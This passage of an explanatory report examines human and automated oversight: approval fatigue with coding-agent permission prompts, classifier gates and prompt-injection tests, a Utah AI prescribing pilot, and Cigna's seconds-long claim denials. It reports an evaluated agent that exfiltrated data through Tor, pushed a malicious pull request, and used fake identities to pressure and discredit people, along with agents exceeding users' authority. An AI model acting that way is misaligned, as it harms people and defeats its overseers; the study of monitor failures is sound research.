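Counting all the drugs together weakens the evidence further. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over Doctronic's nine drug classes, each class would have about 28. After 28 cases without errors, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as about 10%. If the company had to complete 250 cases in every class, as some press accounts reported, the same calculation would limit the error rate in each class to 1.2%. That would take longer, but the state could loosen review for allergy tablets while doctors continued to approve blood thinners.

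### Careless reviewers make the AI look better

Nolla's 95% threshold is also easier to pass when doctors are inattentive. Suppose doctors who read each case properly would agree with the AI 91% of the time, as Doctronic's did. If they read only half the cases and approve the rest without looking, measured agreement rises to 95.5%, and the AI passes.

A doctor who approves prescriptions without checking them can therefore let a bad one through, and those approvals also become evidence for reducing review. A company that employs the reviewers and profits from the next stage has little reason to discourage careless approval. Doctronic's 9% disagreement rate is mildly reassuring because it suggests that at least some of its doctors were reading the cases. Nolla's use of two doctors should also help, if neither sees the other's answer. The state could test reviewers more directly by adding cases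 with known errors to their queue.

When the sample is small, an AI can pass by luck. One with a true agreement rate of 91% would reach at least 95 out of 100 about one time in ten. Raising the threshold would make a lucky pass less likely, but it would also increase the pressure on reviewers to agree, so reviewing more cases would be better.

### What doctors can find in a sample

In phase two, the pharmacy can fill a prescription before any doctor has reviewed it. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for the review, though officials told the board it would happen soon after the prescription. A doctor who finds a mistake within a day may reach the patient before they take the first tablet, but after a month can only stop the rest of a 90-day supply.

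Phase three leaves most prescriptions without any review by a doctor. If Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals in a month and doctors check 10%, they see 100. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The agreement also permits a 5% sampling rate, which lowers the chance to 39%. The chance is also 39% if doctors check 100 cases but recognise only half the errors. A sample of 100 renewals has only a 10% chance of including a fault that affects one in 1,000.

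After three months at the higher rate, the AI would have issued about 30 wrong renewals, and the doctors would have seen about three of them. The chance that they find at least one error in that time is 95%, provided they recognise the errors they see. Random sampling can show that something is going wrong, but it does little for the roughly 27 patients whose wrong renewals no doctor reviewed.

Doctors could protect more patients with the same number of reviews by checking riskier drugs more often. If blood thinners made up 20 of the 1,000 renewals, a 10% random sample would include about two of them. Checking all 20 would take 20 of the sample's 100 reviews. Nolla's plan to review every case with a side effect is also sensible, although it depends on patients reporting them. Some random checks are still needed to find problems that nobody thought to look for.

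### When the model or the patients change

These calculations hold only if future cases resemble past ones. Doctronic plans regular improvements, and its agreement doesn't require a return to phase one after an update. A new version could therefore receive lighter review because of an older version's results. The state can change the terms or end the pilot at any time, but it would first have to notice that the update had made a significant difference.

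One likely update is to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Of every 1,000 requests in the first five months, doctors thought the AI had referred 87 to a doctor unnecessarily. But the AI couldn't distinguish those 87 from the 193 that did need a doctor, so a more permissive version would probably approve some of both. The AI approved none of these requests, so its existing agreement rate can't show how well the new approvals would turn out. The state's policy office has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce the AI's overcaution.

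Extending the service to other treatments raises a similar problem. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs and low-risk new prescriptions such as antibiotics. The service's record of renewing tablets that a doctor had already chosen is poor evidence that it can diagnose an infection. TechTarget reports that Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after it has been accepted, and the changed tool gets less scrutiny than the original did.

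The error rate can also rise if the mix of patients changes, even when the software stays the same. Suppose the AI makes serious errors for 0.2% of patients with simple needs and 3% of patients who take many drugs. If the second group makes up 5% of early users, the overall rate is 0.34%. If it later makes up 40%, the rate rises to 1.32%, almost four times as high. The state's memorandum acknowledges that early users select themselves in unknown ways. They may, for example, be more comfortable with technology or better at describing their symptoms.

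A company could retest an update without much work for doctors by running it on stored cases and having them review only those where the recommendation changes. If the recommendation changed in 60 of 1,250 stored cases, they would read only those 60. This would catch some errors before they reached patients, but the update might also change the questions for patients, and nobody can know how the earlier patients would have answered the new ones. The company would still need doctors to approve new live cases in advance, and those cases should include the drugs and patients that the update affects most.

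## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the developer's computer. Developers can decide for themselves to stop approving an action each time by clicking "don't ask again", and a great many have done so, whereas in Utah a state office decides when doctors may stop checking every prescription. The agent's maker can log each prompt and answer, so coding provides unusually good data on what happens when a system asks for approval all day.

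### How people answer the prompts

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly, and the agent reads the project's files, changes one and runs the tests. Under Claude Code's original default settings, it could read files freely but needed her approval before editing one or running a command. She could also give standing permission for a kind of command, and the agent would then run such commands without asking.

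Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average and that a typical session has about four instructions.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, reports an approval rate of 93%. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent shows them.

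Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is probably right, but the rate alone is weak evidence because a careful user would also approve most commands. In the opening example of 1,000 actions, the good reviewer approved about 98%.

The comparison with plans is also complicated, because users can dislike a plan that isn't dangerous. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The developer may reject a plan because she wants a different design, yet have no opinion on which command lists the largest images. Still, the 39% figure shows that users do read and refuse when the question concerns something they know and care about.

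Many users have stopped some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's figures are 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

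Approving a prompt doesn't always mean that the user trusts the agent. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tests a different design for permissions, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is very small, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't assume that the user wants to give the same answer next time.

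Some prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

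### One dangerous command in a long session

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval prompts. Anthropic's August article contains the most direct measurement of it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

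The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a language model that judges actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

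The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may occur because testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the 13.6%. Even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so regular breaks would have left most of the problem in place.

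### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers didn't own the code and lost nothing if a command wiped a database. Anyone who assumed that the test environment was harmless was correct. A developer with two years of work on her laptop has more reason to read the permission prompts.

Two independent measurements found much higher catch rates. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

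| Who answered | Bad actions among the prompts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Players of the scalex.dev game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The game warned players about threats and scored them, and about a third of the commands were bad, so being suspicious helped them score well. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary coding. Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in that respect, but the game gave people more reason to care about their answers. A developer working on her own project probably falls somewhere between the two, though nobody has tested enough developers with planted dangerous commands to say where.

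Her catch rate would also depend on the command. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 65% approved "npm run analyze", a familiar way to start a script. The script sent data to an outside server, and the game showed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players were also sometimes too wary, and in 45% of cases they blocked a harmless command that clears old build files. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

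Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

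This evidence comes from real work, but users and sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who chose auto mode may be more experienced or may have kept it away from their riskiest projects. Comparing harm rates only among flagged sessions can also mislead. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, which run longer. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones, with serious harm in about six of the manual sessions and seven of the automatic ones. Auto mode would look safer among the flagged sessions but cause slightly more harm overall. A user's broad standing permissions also apply in manual mode, so some of the harmful commands may never have produced a prompt.

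The productivity figure has the same weakness. Among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Fewer interruptions probably help, but the busiest developers also have the most to gain from switching the prompts off. The extra code also creates more work for reviewers.

Anthropic sells the product, and an agent that runs for hours without stopping is worth more to its customers, which is a reason to look for outside evidence. But the main result would hold even if the test understated how well developers do. If they caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own code as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

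### What replaces the person

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run from a script, with no person present, still started in manual mode.

In the version Anthropic described in March, some actions need no check, including reading files and editing files inside the project, where version control keeps the old copy. The classifier judges shell commands and most other actions in two stages. The first stage is fast, gives only a yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it and decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make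 a bad decision. Schulman's leash, by contrast, would have the AI teach its approver.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the developer, or stop if it is running unattended. Human attention therefore goes to sessions where something already seems wrong, and the default when nobody responds is safe. But the developer, like Bainbridge's plant operators, comes in without context and has to work out what the agent has been trying to do.

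The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who performed like the August testers would stop one or two, after answering up to 10,000 prompts.

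Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

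### Independent tests of the classifiers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more of these mistakes about consent. It tested auto mode on 128 tasks written with a clear aim but vague limits, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because file edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all actions that changed anything, never reached the classifier. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

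For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks in November on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

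None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, which suggests they hardly distinguished between the two. They were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker the same 24 actions on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

These results are consistent with the 89%, because the commands in the August study were clearly dangerous, whereas these actions look ordinary and break a limit that the user never stated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. She means her own files, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's as well. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have known them. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. The user does know whose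 files she meant, so this is where people are most likely to have an advantage over a classifier, but Yang et al. didn't test whether tired users would have noticed the colleague's name in the prompt.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*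 (Willison, 2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when the project's own instructions include that step.

### Asking about limits before the work starts

The most useful finding of Yang and colleagues is that checkers miss less when the request states what the agent may act on. They added one sentence to each request setting this limit, for example only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions.

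The sentence worked even better on the agents than on the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended as the user intended rose from 25% to 94%. So stating a limit at the start may prevent more harm than answering every prompt afterwards, and it takes much less time.

A clear rule does not prevent every mistake. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage would be small or reversible. A more important limitation is that Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the rules from the benchmark's answer key. Real users have to think of the rule themselves, and will sometimes get it wrong.

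Yan shows how standing rules can disappoint. One group of participants set them before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the questions came, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action without setting rules. However, a rule for a whole category doesn't state the limits of a task. A user who chooses "ask" for spending money hasn't said that they want a taxi and not a lounge pass.

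Even a perfect statement of limits can't reveal a side effect that nobody expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database command that did what the user had requested but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. The paper's system first runs a command in an isolated copy and gives the approver a report of what changed. In this case, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The typical report is under a kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, so a person could read it in well under a minute. Such a report comes closer to Schulman's informed approval than a prompt that shows only the command, and its facts come from the computer instead of the agent's account of itself.

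### Experienced users interrupt more

Approving fewer actions doesn't have to mean paying less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February while manual approval was still the default, compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next.)

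Anthropic interprets this as a change in method as users gain experience, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Some developers surely work this way, and it suits them better than answering 40 prompts.

The rise in interruptions may simply replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but once the prompts are off, she can only interrupt. The Decoder, a news site about AI, remarked that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users interrupted to supply missing information or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had what they needed in 7%. These figures don't show how often someone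 stopped a harmful action in time. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many harmful actions would be over before anyone reacted.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles the agents in the theorems on asking for help, which call a mentor when they are unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't prove Claude Code asks at the right moments.

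Developers can also catch mistakes when they review the finished code, but that review can't undo a command that has already deleted a database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that code and actions need separate checks, and that researchers know little about whether careful code reviewers are just as careful when they approve an agent's actions.

### A maintainer who refused

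In July 2026, human review of code worked against a determined agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running an evaluation when its monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI staff began investigating within minutes and found that the agent had submitted a malicious pull request to a real open-source project.

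The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute's statement that the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters, much of the credit belongs to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. He warned the maintainer that the change contained a program for installing malware, and the agent then used a false account to try to discredit him.

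The maintainer was in a very different position from a developer answering her fiftieth prompt. The maintainer was responsible for the project, and a second person with no stake in accepting the change had read it. The code couldn't enter the project without approval, so it was safe to leave the pull request unanswered. One success isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers catch malicious changes, since the ones they accept might never be discovered. But it is a good reason to require human approval before code enters a shared project, even if a classifier approves the earlier commands.

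### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond the number of prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The developer has to do her own work while judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the consequences of each step, all of which arrive faster than she can read. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code which passes the tests is correct. These shortcuts usually work, so she practises the underlying skills less and becomes less able to recognise a serious mistake when the agent eventually makes one.

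Developers of AI systems treat approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate and train agents, which creates a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training rewards the agent for that approval, the agent will produce more such summaries, which make later reviewers less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, but tired reviewers are also easier to exploit deliberately.

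Many of their remedies suit a company better than a developer working alone. They suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, reviewing related changes as a batch, and having approval come from someone who doesn't benefit from it. An employer could also watch for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or plant errors to see who catches them. They concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

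The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives users results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This reply is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervise agents, though it is still an open question whether they now supervise them better.

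Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but argue that explanations depend on the same fading judgement, and can be wrong or inspire too much trust. This criticism is fair for a longer explanation beside each prompt, but it applies less to a report of which files a command changed, and hardly at all to a one-sentence instruction that stops the agent from proposing the wrong action.

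Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. They add that training on human approval can't produce it if the approvals come from people who have stopped reading what they approve.

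The fall from 17% to 5% is evidence of a decline within a session. The evidence for a decline over months or years is weaker, because it still comes largely from research into older automation and from early findings, such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A convincing test would follow the same developers for a year, have some of them work regularly without an agent, and compare how many faults each group finds in unfamiliar code.

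Automated approval makes that test more important. Auto mode relieves fatigue by removing nearly all of the prompts, and on the figures above it catches far more of the obvious dangers than the prompts did. But developers then review only the cases that the classifier blocks repeatedly, which are likely to be the hardest to judge, and they get less practice at judging them. An employer that adopts auto mode could use some of the time saved to have developers practice regularly without the agent.

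## Auditing whether reviewers review: insurance denials signed in seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal documents. Patients received a letter with a doctor's signature and couldn't tell how long the doctor had looked at their claim.

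### How the claims reached the doctors

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks claims against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one acceptable. Cigna automatically pays claims that match the list, and software sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

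Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At one minute per claim, reviewing them would have taken about a year of full-time work.

Before PxDx, a nurse and then a doctor looked at a claim before Cigna denied it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to deny it. PxDx made denials cheap. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and added it. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. The requirement that a doctor review each denial had therefore protected patients partly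 because reviews were expensive, and that protection disappeared once a review took about a second.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, it said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors, that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients owe nothing extra even when a claim is denied. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and that the evidence would show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate.

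In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction hardly matters to a patient, because a simple list can be wrong about someone just as a neural network can, and a doctor who doesn't open the file won't notice the error.

Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple. If a doctor only has to check whether a diagnosis code is on a list, a glance may be enough. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer should have doctors review the list instead. Cigna upheld van Terheyden's denial on his first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. A doctor who reviewed that rule could have helped every patient in the same position.

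### The lawsuits

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, because medical directors signed the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument, reasoning that an insurance plan that promises a medical director's decision can't be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also let the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

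At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the court has not found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. Cigna also won important parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits and did not let three of the six patients pursue the other legal claims. Cigna had presented evidence that PxDx did not handle those three patients' insurance claims, and they had no evidence to rebut it, which illustrates how little an outsider can learn from a denial letter.

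Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August, when both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case can proceed on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date was 30 November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. A similar case over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge and forced the company to disclose internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

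### What newer rules add

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to judge medical necessity, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its software isn't AI. The tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, can't rely solely on data about groups, and is open to inspection by regulators. Only a qualified human may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

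California already required a human decision when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches, so repeating that requirement adds little. The duty to consider the individual patient and the power to inspect are more useful additions, because an inspector can ask which parts of a patient's record the tool used.

Other states have written the duty differently. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law firm Reed Smith noted after the Cigna ruling that more states were proposing such limits, which might restrict algorithms that insurers have used for years. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans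 that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. When a clinician takes time to read each file, the company therefore pays more in wages and loses its share of the savings whenever the reading leads to an approval.

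None of these rules requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. An insurer in Arizona could add a line to its form confirming that the doctor used independent judgement, and the doctor could sign that in a second too.

### The signer as a moral crumple zone

A careless signature can hurt the signer too. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

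Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The system had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver was careless to look at a phone, but Uber had also given one person a long, uneventful monitoring task, which people do badly.

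Cigna's doctors fit this description only partly. They had no emergency to react to and could have refused to sign, and the patients sued the company rather than the doctors. But the doctors' names were on the letters, and ProPublica's article named several of them. They also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who spent five minutes on each file would have looked like the least productive in the department.

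Htin would hold a company negligent if it relies on a human overseer without designing the job around human limits. A court would need evidence of the overseer's working conditions, which an audit can provide. A log showing one second per claim may embarrass the doctor, but combined with a record of the doctor's workload, it also shows who made a proper review impossible.

### Checklists and experiments

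Langer and colleagues describe a range of ways to test human oversight, from checklists, which take little effort, to experiments, which take much more. A checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act might cover whether overseers have learned about automation bias, whether their training included the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. A missing item shows that overseers lack something they need, such as a way to stop the system. But a complete checklist doesn't show that they stop the system when they should.

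Cigna could have satisfied many items on a checklist. A doctor signed each denial, and the company says its coverage policies rest on published research and its letters explained how to appeal. A better checklist would include calculations, such as the number of decisions per hour of reviewers' time. But Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist could grow forever, because every item can be made more specific.

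In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice its errors and correct them properly. This tests what matters under the law, but running the experiment takes training in psychology or a similar field. Results from one hospital or bank may not apply to another, and nobody has settled whether a company should repeat the test after each update or change of staff.

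Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. But a process like PxDx might pass the checklist easily and never reach the experiment. It would be safer to require experiments, whatever the checklist result, wherever a system makes many decisions or a wrong one does serious harm.

### Reading the logs

Logs of review time cost almost nothing to collect and can prove that a review didn't happen, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that a review did happen, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and a company can have its software hold each claim on the screen for 30 seconds.

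An average review time can also hide whether any claims were reviewed. An average of about 1.2 seconds could mean that doctors spend 0.2 seconds on 98% of claims and 50 seconds on the other 2%, or that they spend 1.2 seconds on every claim and review none of them. An auditor should therefore ask how review times are distributed and how they vary with the difficulty of the case.

Mitchell and colleagues count shrinking review times as a warning sign, along with complicated work that takes no longer to review than simple work. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. An insurer could count how often a doctor opens the file or phones the patient's clinic before refusing an expensive treatment. This is harder to fake than time on the screen, though a doctor under pressure can open a file and close it without reading it.

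Auditors can also easily measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. Suppose the software wrongly recommends denial in 3% of claims. A doctor who catches every mistake still has about a 5% chance of agreeing with 100 recommendations in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a run of that length proves little. The chance of 300 in a row is about one in 10,000. But this calculation requires the software's true error rate, which the auditor rarely knows.

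Comparing doctors avoids part of this problem. If the insurer assigns claims at random, each doctor should see about the same share of mistaken recommendations. When one doctor overturns 4% of thousands of recommendations and another overturns 0.1%, at least one of them is getting many cases wrong. An auditor can find out which by reading a sample of each doctor's cases. Requiring a set rate of disagreement would be a bad idea, because doctors could meet it by overturning recommendations at random. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

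### A second reviewer

A second doctor who reviews the same claims without seeing the first one's answers can help estimate how many real mistakes the first one misses. Suppose doctor A finds 30 wrong denials among 1,000, doctor B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24, which suggests that A catches 75% of mistakes. If A's 30 are 75% of the total, there were 40 wrong denials. Together they found 36, so they both missed about four.

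This calculation assumes that the mistakes B finds are no easier for A to spot than the rest. If both miss the same difficult cases, for example because the file lacks a laboratory result, the true number of mistakes is higher. The double reviews in Utah's prescribing pilot had the same weakness.

A company can also choose a second reviewer who is likely to agree. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid the $350 bill after an appeal that had taken months. A second reviewer should therefore work outside the company, or at least have no stake in the outcome.

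Appeals are a form of second review, but the patients who appeal are not a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 denied patients appeal and 40 win, the insurer has lost 80% of the appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if every denial that wasn't appealed was correct, to 99%, if none of them was. The claim that UnitedHealth's algorithm has a 90% error rate, which Potter found circulating on social media in 2026, has the same problem, because the lawsuit bases it on denials that patients appealed. An auditor who wants the overall rate has to draw a random sample from all denials, including those that patients never appealed.

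### Planted errors and the airport record

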